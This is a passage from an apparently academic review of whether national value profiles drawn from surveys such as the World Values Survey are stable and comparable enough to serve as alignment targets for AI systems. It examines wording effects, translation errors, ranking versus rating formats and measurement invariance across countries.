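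Researchers can estimate how much of a country's movement could come from the choice of respondents. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) traced the paths of 40 countries across the Inglehart–Welzel map from wave 4 to wave 7 of the WVS. It used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing respondents and recalculating each path. For 19 countries, the results were too uncertain to tell whether the country had kept moving in one direction or doubled back. A bootstrap reuses the recorded answers, so it doesn't reveal errors from question wording or translation.

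### The argument for a fixed input

Few developers explain why a profile needs no revision, but the reasoning can be reconstructed. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did something similar for tests of language models' cultural alignment: they wrote down three assumptions behind the tests and then checked each one. For national value profiles, the argument has four premises:

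1. Another reasonable wording of the questions would give nearly the same profile.
2. Another sample of the same population would give nearly the same profile.
3. Another survey year within the system's service life would give nearly the same profile.
4. The variation that remains does not alter what the system does.

If all four are true, the developer can enter the profile once as exact numbers. A fifth premise is necessary only when the system compares or combines countries:

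5. The same score means the same thing in every country.

The first three premises concern level stability, and the fourth concerns decision stability. The less stable the survey results are, the more the argument depends on a system that tolerates variation. If a system would make the same choices with any plausible profile, the survey's instability doesn't matter. The small differences that the first three premises allow can also add up. Belarus's weight of 0.56 would stay above 0.5 after a drop of 0.02 from wording, 0.02 from sampling or 0.03 from the passage of time, but all three together would lower it to 0.49.

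The premise about wording would be weakened if researchers randomly gave respondents in the same survey different versions of a question and got clearly different profiles. The argument is only as strong as its definition of "reasonable", which someone has to fix before looking at the results. In Brennan's terms, the investigator must state the universe of admissible observations, meaning all the versions of the measurement they would accept. A question about attendance at religious services probably falls outside it, because it measures a habit. Counting only people who call religion *very* important, which changes the scoring rule but not the wording, is harder to exclude. A developer who considers both scoring rules acceptable should test both.

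"Nearly" also needs a definition. Khan and colleagues compared how much superficial format changes shift language models' answers with how much human answers typically differ between countries. The same comparison would suit a human survey used to rank countries. For a system with a cut-off at 0.5, the relevant comparison is with the distance to the cut-off, which is 0.01 for Russia and 0.44 for Georgia.

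AI researchers sometimes take the premise about samples for granted. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that the WVS has more than 1,000 questionnaires per country and concludes that the data reflect real human behaviour "to some extent". A difference larger than the developer can accept between two independent surveys that asked the same questions in the same country at about the same time would count against the premise. So would evidence that people who couldn't be reached, or who skipped the question, differ from those who answered.

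A value profile has to hold from the time of the interviews until people stop using the system. If the interviews took place in 2017 and people use the system until 2031, that is 14 years. The profile would not be stable if repeated surveys with the same question and comparable methods showed a change too large to be measurement error. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) takes the more optimistic view that the core WVS items "have demonstrated consistent patterns across decades". But a consistent pattern may mean only that the countries have kept their order, which they could do even if all 34 European weights fell together. Daryani and colleagues object that most audits of language models treat a nation's culture as a fixed point, although a trajectory would describe it better.

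To test the premise about decisions, the developer has to run the system with several plausible profiles and compare its choices, because survey data alone aren't enough. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues apply a related standard, called minimal decision divergence, when they merge value systems. It requires decisions based on the merged system to stay as close as possible to those based on each original system. For a repeated survey, the developer would compare decisions based on the old profile with decisions based on the new one. A single reversed choice disproves the premise as stated, although a developer might reasonably accept a few reversals in unimportant cases.

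The fifth premise matters for the consensus of 34 countries, where Poland's 0.80 and Sweden's 0.31 enter the same formula. It would fail if people who care equally about religion gave different answers depending on their country, for instance because "rather important" is a stronger phrase in one language than in another. *Measuring the Machine* states that checks have ensured the WVS items are comparable across societies. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* cites an article whose title is a question about how comparable the survey's value orientations are. A system that serves only Poland and uses only Polish answers doesn't need this premise, but its developer still has to know what Polish respondents mean by "important".

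## Effects of question wording, answer format and translation

The first premise for treating the profile as a fixed input is that another reasonable wording of the questions would give nearly the same profile. The best test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of a question. The groups should then hold much the same values, so a large difference in their answers must come from the question. But a developer has to decide which question to use before its wording matters.

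### Which question about religion

The EVS has at least four questions that could supply a religiosity weight. Respondents say how important religion is in their lives, whether they consider themselves religious regardless of churchgoing, how important God is to them on a ten-point scale, and how often they attend services. Lera-Leri and colleagues used the first. With any of the others, the weight would become:

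new weight = w × (share of the religious who still count) + (1 − w) × (share of the others who now count)

Here w is the published weight, and "the religious" are the people who call religion very or rather important. The formula shows how many people would have to change groups to take a country across 0.5, if nobody moved the other way (own calculations from the published weights):

| Country | Published weight | Change that would take it across 0.5 |
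|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.51 | 2% of the religious no longer count |
| Italy | 0.66 | 24% of the religious no longer count |
| Denmark | 0.24 | 34% of the others now count |

Almost any change of item would alter Russia's weight. Italy's could fall below 0.5 if the developer counted only people who attend services every month, because an Italian can consider religion important and go to church only at Christmas and Easter. If a third of religious Italians did that, the weight would be 0.44. Denmark's weight could rise if the developer used the question about being a religious person, since some people may call themselves religious but say religion has little importance in their lives. The same EVS respondents answer all these questions, so a developer can count how many people change groups without a new survey.

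The question about God has ten answer options and no set cutoff for counting someone as religious, so researchers must also choose one, such as 6 or more or 9 or more.

Attendance at religious services doesn't mean the same thing in every religion. Muslim women, for instance, have no duty to go to the mosque. For Islamic societies, the instructions in the master questionnaire for the fifth WVS wave were therefore to ask how often people pray, but the data file stores answers about prayer and attendance in the same variable. Rudnev (2016), in *“Church attendance” question in WVS-5*, checked what ten of the national teams had asked. Only Morocco and Malaysia had clearly asked about prayer alone. Turkey, Indonesia, Mali and others had asked about attendance, and Jordan had split the question in two. Rudnev says he speaks none of the languages and relied on machine translation, so some details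 may be wrong. Still, comparing Morocco with Turkey on this variable probably means comparing prayer with mosque attendance.

### Whether "not religious" can mean "permissive"

The weight for permissiveness is what remains after subtracting the religious share. In each of the nine countries listed earlier, people who find religion unimportant are more accepting of divorce and of homosexual couples as parents than religious people are, but often only slightly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference on parenthood ranges from 0.03 in Russia to 0.29 in Poland. Non-religious people's scores on the same item vary far more between countries, from −0.60 in Georgia to 0.61 in Sweden (own calculations). A person's country therefore predicts the answer much better than their religiosity does.

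As a result, the permissiveness weight can badly misrepresent a whole country's views. It is 0.78 in Czechia and 0.34 in Italy, yet the average answer on divorce is 0.25 in both. Sweden's weight is lower than Czechia's, at 0.69, but its average on divorce is 0.70 (own calculations). Many Czechs care little about religion but still have reservations about divorce.

A developer could measure permissiveness directly, for example from the items on whether abortion and homosexuality can be justified. This measure would have to exclude the divorce item, which is already used for a judgement score, to avoid counting the same answers twice. Separate measures also wouldn't have to add up to 1, so a country could score high on both religiosity and permissiveness, or low on both, which the published construction doesn't allow.

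### Jobs instead of prices

The best-documented wording experiment concerns an item on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Respondents read four goals for their country and choose the most important and the second most important:

- maintaining order in the nation
- giving people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Respondents who pick maintaining order and fighting rising prices count as materialists, people who put physical and economic security first. Those who pick more say in government and free speech count as postmaterialists, and everyone else is mixed.

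Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, suspected that the question misclassifies people when inflation is low and unemployment is high. It has no option about jobs, so someone who fears losing their job but isn't worried about prices has to choose among the three goals that aren't about prices, and can't be classified as a materialist.

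They tested this in Canada in February 1996, when inflation was 1.6% and unemployment 9.7%. They sent a postal questionnaire to people who had taken part in earlier national telephone surveys, and 65% replied. A random half, 709 respondents, saw the standard list. The other 696 saw "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices". In the first group, 15% chose prices as the most important goal, while 52% of the second group chose jobs.

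The researchers ran similar experiments in western and eastern Germany in 1996 and 1997, with interviewers and with an option on fighting unemployment. In the table, the balance is the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists, the usual summary of this question:

| Sample | Materialists, prices version | Materialists, jobs version | Balance, prices version | Balance, jobs version |
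|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1996 | 25% | 38% | −8 | −27 |
| Western Germany, 1996 | 30% | 42% | −14 | −35 |
| Eastern Germany, 1996 | 35% | 53% | −24 | −51 |
| Western Germany, 1997 | 26% | 43% | −9 | −37 |
| Eastern Germany, 1997 | 31% | 52% | −22 | −50 |

Changing one answer option moved the balance by 19 to 28 points, more than the 16 points that separated Canada and eastern Germany in 1996 with the standard wording. But Canada was the least materialist and eastern Germany the most with both wordings (own comparison). In Brennan's terms, most of the change was a wording effect that lowered all three scores, and only a small part was a country-by-wording effect.

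In the 1997 German surveys, the same people also answered both versions, about 15 minutes apart. On average, 34% changed category. Some of this is probably ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always give the same answer even to an identical question, but inconsistency alone would move people in both directions. Among western Germans who answered the prices version first, 69% of the postmaterialists left that category when they answered the jobs version, while only about 1% of the mixed group and none of the materialists became postmaterialists.

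The standard question is supposed to measure whether people put economic security first, and losing a job threatens that security at least as much as inflation does. The theory gives no reason to ask about prices rather than jobs. Jobs and prices are different subjects, so the experiment arguably compares two questions rather than two wordings, but a developer who accepts the standard version would still struggle to explain why the jobs version is unreasonable.

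Whether the difference in wording affects an AI system depends on how the system uses the survey. A system that follows the larger of the two groups would favour materialist goals in all five samples, with either wording. A system that requires a majority would reach a different result in eastern Germany in 1996, where the change in wording raises the materialist share from 35% to 53%. A benchmark that scores a model on a country's most common answer would also have a different correct answer. In western Germany in 1996, order was the most common first choice with the standard list, at 41%, but jobs led by 40% to 35% with the other list.

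Clarke and colleagues went further and argued that much of the shift towards postmaterialism recorded in Western Europe since the early 1980s came from the question and the state of the economy. Inglehart and his co-workers instead attributed the trend to younger generations replacing older ones. The experiments can't settle this dispute because they cover only two years, but they show that a score from this item partly reflects which economic problem was in the news during the interviews.

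### New sentences for old portraits

The ESS changed the wording of its entire values questionnaire when it introduced the new portraits in Round 12. Sommer and colleagues present the revision as an improvement, partly because a respondent could agree with one sentence of an old two-sentence portrait and disagree with the other. The revision also changes what some items measure. One self-direction portrait used to describe someone who likes being creative and doing things in an original way. It now reads "it is important to this person to develop their own opinions", which someone who is not creative may still agree with.

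The researchers tested the new portraits in 21 interviews in Arabic, German and Russian, asking participants to explain how they understood each sentence. Most had no difficulty. But several Ukrainian refugees said the war had changed them and asked whether to answer as the people they were before it or as the people they had become. The researchers then added the word "now" to the introduction. Twenty-one interviews can't show how much a national average will move, but they show that some people need to know which period of their lives a question is about.

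### Who "most people" are

The trust question used for the Inglehart–Welzel map doesn't specify who "most people" are. If respondents in one country think of strangers and those in another think of neighbours and colleagues, the same answer reflects different levels of trust.

In *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?*, Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) estimated whom respondents have in mind when they answer the standard trust question. They used WVS data from 51 countries, which included that question and newer ones about trust in particular groups, some familiar and some not. Respondents are probably thinking of strangers if the answers about “most people” follow the answers about unfamiliar groups, and of a narrower circle if they follow the answers about familiar groups. The researchers call the size of this circle the radius of trust.

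In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant outsiders, as the question intends. But the radius of trust was wider in rich countries and much narrower in Confucian ones. In an interview for The Local's *Survey* (2011), Welzel said South Korea had the narrowest radius, followed by Thailand and China.

When the researchers adjusted the scores for the radius of trust, South Korea fell 18 places and Thailand 17, while Argentina, Poland and Slovenia were among the countries that rose most, according to Marginal Revolution's *How far does the radius of trust extend?* (2014). Sweden, Norway and Switzerland stayed at the top. The post attributes the shifts to people's trust in government and other institutions, but the adjustment concerns trust in familiar and unfamiliar people.

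In the jobs experiment, everyone's score moved in the same direction and the order held, but here identical words, even if well translated, raised South Korea's position relative to Argentina's. A developer therefore can't rely on ranks either. The adjusted scores aren't necessarily the correct ones, because they depend on the researchers' estimate of the radius. They would also be of little use to a system that needs to know whether people trust their neighbours.

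### Rating values or ranking them

Researchers can use the same list of values and ask respondents either to rate each one separately or to rank them. Respondents can rate every value as very important, but in a ranking they can only move one value up by moving another down.

*The Measurement of Values for Children* describes an experiment in the 1980 American General Social Survey that compared ranking with rating. All respondents saw the same 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, good manners and obedience, and were randomly assigned to one of the two formats. In the ranking format, they chose the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. This gave each quality a score from 5 to 1. In the rating format, they rated every quality from 5 ("extremely important") to 1 ("not at all important").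 The analysis covered only parents.

In *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), Alwin and Krosnick found that rankings and ratings put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole but differed on how the values relate to each other. Earlier research with rankings had found a dimension running from self-direction to conformity. A ranking encourages such an opposition, because a parent who moves obedience up has to move something else down. With ratings, a parent can give both obedience and curiosity the top mark. Some parents also rate everything highly, which makes all the qualities appear positively correlated.

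A similar order helps a system that only needs to know which value a country puts first. It helps less with value weights, which also measure how much more one value matters than another. In an invented example, people rate honesty 4.6 and obedience 4.2 on average, and 70% rank honesty above obedience. Dividing the ratings by their sum gives weights of 0.52 and 0.48, while the rankings give 0.70 and 0.30. The order is the same, but a developer who used the rankings would give honesty far more influence.

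Centring the ratings, as Schwartz's method does, only partly solves this. According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, centring reduces some of the bias in comparisons between groups but leaves the ratings' underlying structure unchanged. A respondent who gives two values the same mark still has equal scores for them after centring.

Researchers disagree about which format is better. The same report cites studies in which rankings were slightly more consistent over time, while ratings were somewhat better at predicting other things about the respondent. It also cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) concluded in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are more valid. Researchers have had a similar argument about the postmaterialism question since 1973, when Inglehart asked Europeans to rank twelve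 national goals (Hino and Imai, 2008).

A third format asks respondents to compare values two at a time and say how strongly they prefer one. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* tested it against rating scales modelled on those of the ESS, using questions about liberal democracy. The paired comparisons took longer but gave more reliable and more valid measures. They also come closest to measuring how much of one good thing people would give up for another, which is what a value weight is meant to express. None of the three large European surveys uses this format for its main values questions, so a developer who wanted such data would probably have to collect it.

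### An option that respondents didn't have

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Awad and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, each a choice between two outcomes that differed in such things as the number, age, sex and social status of the people who would die. For each country with enough visitors, the researchers estimated how much each characteristic raised the chance that visitors would spare someone. Preferences varied by region. For example, the preference for sparing the young over the old was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere.

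Visitors to the Moral Machine website couldn't say that a characteristic should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked similar questions but added the option of treating both sides equally. Most respondents chose this option when the people at risk differed in personal characteristics such as sex or social status. A developer who used the original results would have programmed a preference between groups that most of these respondents rejected when they could.

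One argument for the forced choice is that a developer has to decide what happens when the brakes have failed and the car will hit one of two people, and "treat them equally" doesn't determine which way to steer. But the developer could follow that answer by having the car ignore age and status or choose at random, and a country whose people want that is different from one whose people want the car to save the young.

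The missing option can also change how countries compare. Here are two invented countries:

| Country | Spare the young, two options | Spare the young, three options | Spare the old, three options | Treat equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Country A could favour the young more strongly than country B when people have two options, yet twice as many people in B as in A could want the car to put the young first when there are three. Bigman and Gray didn't repeat the study across all the Moral Machine's countries, so their results don't show whether real countries would switch ranks like this. The original data don't show this either, because they don't separate people who firmly prefer the young from people who picked them only because there was no third option.

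### Translation

Cross-national surveys are translated into dozens of languages, and a translation mistake can change a country's result by more than any effect in the experiments above. The sociologist Charles Kurzman gives examples in a 2014 article for Good Authority. He found them by looking for WVS answers that had changed improbably fast between two waves and then comparing the questionnaires.

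| Country | Intended question | Earlier translation | Earlier approval | Later approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Having the army rule | The role of the military | 99% (2001) | about 33% (2006) |
| Iran | Having the army rule | Strong government | about 83% (2000) | about 33% (2007) |
| Albania | Having the army rule | Having military rules | about 83% (1998) | about 13% (2002) |
| Indonesia | Having the army rule | Having clear rules about the armed forces | 96% (2001) | 95% (2006) |

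Albania and Iran had switched to a translation that clearly referred to a military regime or government. In Indonesia, the later questionnaire dropped the word "clear" but still asked about rules, and approval hardly changed. The first round alone would have suggested that all four countries wanted a military dictatorship.

Several years passed between the surveys, and each had new respondents, so some of the change may be real. Kurzman also couldn't find Vietnam's 2006 questionnaire and only infers that its translation had improved. Jordan, a rough comparison, used the same straightforward translation both times, and support for army rule rose from 59% to 74%. Opinion can evidently move by 15 points without a change of wording, but falls of 66 points in Vietnam and 70 in Albania would be hard to explain without one.

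Reported approval of military rule in Pakistan fell from 40% in 1997 to 4% in 2001, with a military coup in between. The questionnaires weren't available online, so Kurzman leaves open whether the wording or public opinion had changed.

Values in the stricter sense have the same problem. In Peru, the share who considered unselfishness an important quality for children rose from 16% in 1996 to 50% in 2001, after the questionnaire's translation of "unselfishness" changed from thinking of others, or altruism, to *solidaridad*. Both are reasonable Spanish translations of a word without an exact equivalent. This is stronger evidence against the first premise than the Vietnamese error, because a developer can exclude an obvious error from the acceptable wordings more easily than *solidaridad*.

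In their guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) warn that poor translation can ruin an otherwise sound project. For the new ESS portraits, the organisers commissioned trial translations into five languages before settling the English text, gave translators notes on the intended meaning and had an outside company check their work. Some differences still remain. English can refer to "this person" as "they", but the French word for person is feminine, so the pronoun that follows is *elle* ("she").

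Comparisons between AI models and survey respondents can also be affected by translation. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* tested its models on the ESS questions only in English, although most respondents had answered in other languages. Some of the measured distance between a model and a country could therefore come from the translation, and the models might also have answered differently in Polish or Greek.

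### When averaging several items helps

Researchers can fairly reply to much of this evidence that they rarely rely on one question. If one item makes a country look too religious and another makes it look not religious enough, averaging the two partly cancels the errors.

How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors are related. If each of k items has a wording error of typical size s, and the correlation between any two errors is r, the typical error of the average is:

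error of the average = s × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

Adding questions helps little when their errors are correlated. If five items each have a typical error of 0.10 and the errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by 0.045. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the average is typically off by 0.077, and using a hundred items would reduce this only to 0.071 (own calculations).

In the Vietnamese survey of 2001, three neighbouring items were mistranslated in the same way. The translator rendered army rule as "the role of the military", rule by a strong leader who can ignore parliament as the role of a leader, and government by experts as the role of experts in government decisions. Approval of the three was 99%, 99% and 98% in 2001, and about 33%, 9% and 33% in 2006. An index that averaged them would have fallen from 99% to 25% (own calculation), so combining the items would not have protected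 against the errors.

A shared answer format causes the same problem. If people in one country tend to rate everything highly, all of that country's ratings will be too high, and so will their average. Centring reduces this error. Statistical tests of comparability can sometimes detect items that work differently in one country, but an error that shifts all the items together is harder to detect.

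Averaging does more to reduce errors from the questions on national goals and trust, the two weaknesses on the Inglehart–Welzel map, because they are only two of the five main indicators of self-expression. If the five counted equally, an error in the trust item would move the score by only a fifth of the error's size. That could still matter for countries close together on the map, but South Korea wouldn't drop 18 places on self-expression merely because it dropped 18 on trust.

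Many AI uses of surveys, however, compare a model with respondents on each question before averaging, as the benchmark by Jian and colleagues does. If a question is mistranslated, the reference answer is wrong, and a model loses marks for describing the country correctly. Opposite errors on other questions can't cancel this out, because the benchmark averages distances, which are never negative.

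The European religiosity weight comes from a single survey item, so there are no other items to offset an error in it. Averaging the answers on the importance of religion, the importance of God and being a religious person would probably make the weight steadier. But a developer who did this would still count Czechs who don't care about God or the church as permissive about divorce.

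## Whether scores can be compared across countries

A developer who ranks countries or merges their profiles also needs the fifth premise, that the same score means the same thing in every country. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance. It holds when people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers, apart from chance, whatever their country. A bad translation or a national habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out can violate it.

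### How a difference in intercepts creates a false gap

Most tests of measurement invariance start from a model of how a person answers one item:

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value is the person's true position on, say, religiosity, which nobody can observe. The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one point. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose value is zero. The error is everything else that affected that person's answer, and it averages out over a large sample.

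Each country can have its own intercept and loading for every item. Researchers check three levels of invariance in turn:

- Configural invariance requires the same items to have substantial loadings in every country, so that the same set of questions measures the value everywhere.
- Metric invariance also requires the loadings to be equal, so that a one-point difference in the value changes the answer by the same amount everywhere.
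- Scalar invariance also requires the intercepts to be equal. Only then can researchers safely compare the countries' averages.

Here are three invented countries whose residents answer an item on a ten-point scale:

| Country | Intercept | Loading | Average answer if the true value is 5 | Average answer if the true value is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
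| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

If people in A and B are equally religious, B's average is still one point higher because its intercept is one point higher. Interviewing more people wouldn't reduce this gap. If both countries had a true value of 5, a system that classifies countries with averages above 5.5 as religious would include B but not A. Even if A's true value were 6 and B's were 5, A would average 5.8 and rank below B. Country C has the same intercept as A but a higher loading, so C's average is higher than A's even when their true values are equal, and the gap grows from 1.0 to 1.6 points as that shared value rises.

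Researchers can't observe a value directly, so they need several questions about it to test whether scores are comparable across countries. Suppose a survey has three questions about religion. If countries A and B give the same answers to two of them and B is a point higher on the third, the third question probably works differently in B. But if B is a point higher on all three, the model gives B a higher religiosity score, and the test detects no problem even if the real cause is a habit of giving high ratings.

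The standard test, multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, fits the model to all countries at once. Researchers first let the loadings and intercepts vary across countries, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well. If the model fits much worse after either constraint, that level of invariance fails. Whether a scale passes depends partly on convention, because researchers must choose a cutoff. Under one common rule, invariance fails if a fit index on which 1 is perfect drops by more than 0.01 and a second index also worsens. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* notes that this rule came from simulations with only two groups, and that a limit of 0.02 may be better for surveys of more than ten countries.

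This test can't be used on the European religiosity weight, because the weight comes from one item. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, cites the rule that researchers have to assume comparability when they have only a single item. Even two items are too few for the standard method. A developer could test three items together (the importance of religion, the importance of God, and being a religious person), but the result would apply to that three-item scale, not to the one-item weight.

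### How many countries pass

Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and Welzel's later pair of secular and emancipative values, on WVS data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that most of these scores are comparable only among a few Western post-industrial societies. Other researchers had already had difficulty with the self-expression dimension. Rudnev (2016) recalls in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that his own attempt never produced a usable result because the countries differed too much.

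Sokolov found Alemán and Woods's test of emancipative values too narrow. It used 11 of the index's 12 items and covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by one country each. Sokolov tested all ten zones. The index has four components: autonomy (which qualities children should learn), choice (whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified), equality (between men and women) and voice (free speech and a say in decisions).

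The index failed at the configural level. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was very low, statistically insignificant or negative. Sokolov had to leave out the free speech item in five zones to get a result. He acknowledges that standard factor analysis doesn't suit the autonomy and voice items, which ask people to choose from a list. But the equality component also failed, and its items use ordinary rating scales.

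Choice did better, though only on an easier test. When loadings and intercepts had to be exactly equal across the ten zones, the fit index fell from 1.00 to 0.56. Sokolov then used approximate Bayesian invariance, which lets each country's loadings and intercepts differ slightly from the average. When he compared individual countries, he allowed a variance of 0.05, so 95% of the intercepts may lie up to 0.44 above or below the average (own calculation). Choice passed in four of the six WVS waves. It passed in one more once he exempted the item on homosexuality, and in the remaining wave after he also removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. In several Muslim countries, attitudes to homosexuality were only weakly related to attitudes to abortion and divorce.

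Later simulations make this result less certain. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* cites evidence that the variance may need to be as low as 0.005 to 0.01 to rank countries accurately. Sokolov's own checks supported limits between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the wave. His corrected country averages also correlated at only 0.82 to 0.94 with the simple averages most people use, so some countries changed rank.

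In the European example, the divorce scores therefore have better support than the religiosity weights, because the divorce item belongs to the choice component. The item on homosexual couples as parents is not part of that component.

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested the ESS's 21 value portraits in 20 countries. After merging some neighbouring values that they couldn't separate in the answers, they found equal loadings across all the countries, but not equal intercepts. This pattern is common, according to *How to Obtain Comparable Measures for Cross-National Comparisons*. Researchers can therefore study how values relate to other attitudes in all 20 countries, but can compare average scores only within smaller groups of countries. Later studies using approximate methods found more comparability. Sokolov cites one that found universalism comparable across countries and ESS rounds,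 and another that found a revised set of portraits approximately comparable across Europe. These results may not hold for the new portraits in Round 12.

Another approximate method, alignment, looks for the set of country averages that leaves as few large differences in loadings and intercepts as possible. Its developers consider the averages reliable if no more than 20% to 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ clearly between countries. Lomazzi (2018), in *Using Alignment Optimization to Test the Measurement Invariance of Gender Role Attitudes*, applied it to the WVS questions on the roles of men and women, removing first an item and then countries until the result was acceptable:

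| Items | Countries | Loadings and intercepts that differ clearly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 | 50.8% |
| 4 | 59 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 47 | 26.9% |
| 4 | 34 | 21.0% |

Lomazzi found 27 countries comparable with the standard test, but only after exempting two loadings and two intercepts. With the alignment method, 34 passed, and only 18 countries are on both lists (own count). Spain and the United States passed only the standard test. Egypt and Pakistan passed with the alignment method, although the standard procedure had excluded them at the start because the four-item model didn't fit them. A developer therefore can't rely on either list to show which countries are comparable. The alignment method also left out 25 countries, including Germany and Japan, and a developer with users there can't drop them as easily as a researcher can drop them from a study.

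*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* kept all 60 countries in the sixth WVS wave. It tested whether people consider free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women essential to democracy. Neither the standard test nor the Bayesian method established that scores were comparable across countries. Under the alignment method, 37% to 55% of the countries had a clearly different intercept, depending on the item. The method still recovered the countries' averages almost perfectly in simulated data, but such a simulation assumes the fitted model is true, so it can't show that the model describes real respondents.

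### Response styles

Even with a perfect translation, people differ in how they use an answer scale. Some tend to agree with any statement, some prefer the end points, and others avoid them. If one of these habits is more common in one country than in another, it shifts or stretches that country's averages.

Sokolov gives an example in which two countries are equally favourable to something and should both average about 3.5 on a four-point scale of agreement. If people in one country choose the end point and people in the other avoid it, the averages approach 4 and 3 respectively. The false gap is then about one point, a third of the range from 1 to 4. This is an extreme case, and Sokolov cites research that found national differences in response style are often small.

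These habits can affect the European numbers in different ways. The religiosity weight counts "very" and "rather" important together, so it doesn't matter whether religious people prefer the stronger option. The judgement scores are averages, so a preference for end points pushes them away from zero. The parenthood item also asks for agreement with a statement, so a habit of agreeing raises its score. If answers are scored in equal steps and a tenth of respondents answer one step closer to agreement than they mean to, the score rises by 0.05 (own calculation), which equals the entire score of non-religious Italians.

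Centring the Schwartz scores removes one of these errors. If people in one country rate every portrait half a point too high, centring removes exactly that half point. But it would also remove a real difference if people in that country cared more about everything.

Centring doesn't correct for respondents who exaggerate the differences between their ratings. If they stretch every difference by half, a true priority of +0.4 becomes +0.6. Centring also does little to correct a fault in one item. Suppose a translation makes the humility portrait more attractive and raises its rating by 0.5. Tradition has two portraits, so its average rises by 0.25, and the average over all 21 portraits rises by 0.02. After centring, tradition is still 0.23 too high, and each of the other nine values is 0.02 too low (own calculations).

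### The case for judging an index by its outside links

Inglehart and Welzel accept that the answers to their questions are related differently in different countries, but deny that this makes their scores invalid. Their paper *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015) argues that researchers should judge an index by how well it matches facts outside the survey.

They first point out that their index describes societies rather than personalities. Choice and voice correlate at only 0.22 among individuals but at 0.62 among countries. They attribute the difference to random errors in individual answers, which cancel out in a national average.

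They also say that critics apply the wrong model. The equation for an answer assumes that the value causes the answers, as an infection causes both fever and a cough, so the answers should correlate. In a formative index, the items are instead components that researchers add up. In an example from *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, one person thinks that in a democracy religious authorities interpret the laws, while another thinks that the army takes over from an incompetent government. Neither belief implies the other, but someone who holds both misunderstands democracy more than someone who holds only one. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2015) defends this kind of measurement in general but describes it as a minority position.

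For Welzel and Inglehart, the decisive evidence is that their value scores account for 60% to 80% of the differences between some 100 countries in areas such as economic development and institutional performance. When Rudnev criticised the paper, Welzel replied that demanding internal coherence leads scholars to reject indices with powerful links to the outside world (Rudnev, 2016, *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*).

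Meaningless scores would be unlikely to correlate with outside facts in this way, so the argument shows that the scores contain information about real differences between countries, but not that any country's score is at the right level. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the correlations unchanged. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make the general point in their title, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, although they share some of Welzel's doubts about relying on a single statistical test.

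Averaging people's answers also doesn't remove an error that affects everyone in a country. Sokolov simulated 100 countries in which two attitudes correlated at about 0.25. When he added errors that affected whole countries and were similar for both attitudes, the correlation between the national averages rose to 0.55. The simulated countries had almost the same true averages, so the errors had more influence than they would among countries as different as Sweden and Pakistan. He found a smaller effect in real data, where the simple averages for choice exaggerated its link with people's willingness to fight for their country by about 13%.

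A correlation between an index and an outside measure also doesn't show which part of the index is responsible. The whole emancipative index correlates with a measure of effective democracy at 0.83, and its choice component alone correlates at 0.81. The voice component adds nothing once choice is included.

The formative argument fits some indices better than others. Lomazzi notes that Inglehart himself established the map's two dimensions with factor analysis, which assumes that values cause the answers. She also cites the objection that a formative index may measure a concept that exists only in the researcher's mind. That is a serious problem for an alignment target, which is supposed to represent what respondents value.

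### The dispute over what a failed test means

In a later paper, *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) criticize the tests themselves. They argue that a test can fail because answer scales have a top and a bottom. When a country's average is close to one end, the answers have little room to vary, so the items can't correlate strongly even if everyone understands them correctly.

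If half the people in one country accept abortion and the same half accept divorce, the correlation between the two answers is 1. In a country where 5% accept abortion and 20% accept divorce, the correlation can't exceed 0.46 (own calculation), even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. A test for similar correlations would find a difference between these countries, even though nobody misunderstood a question.

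Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, make three objections:

- Welzel and his co-workers don't give enough theoretical reasons for treating values as formative.
- Statisticians already have factor models for answers in ordered categories, which can handle scales whose averages lie near an end point.
- Validation by outside facts assumes comparability and so can't replace a test of it. A researcher who correlates national scores with national wealth has already placed all the countries on one scale.

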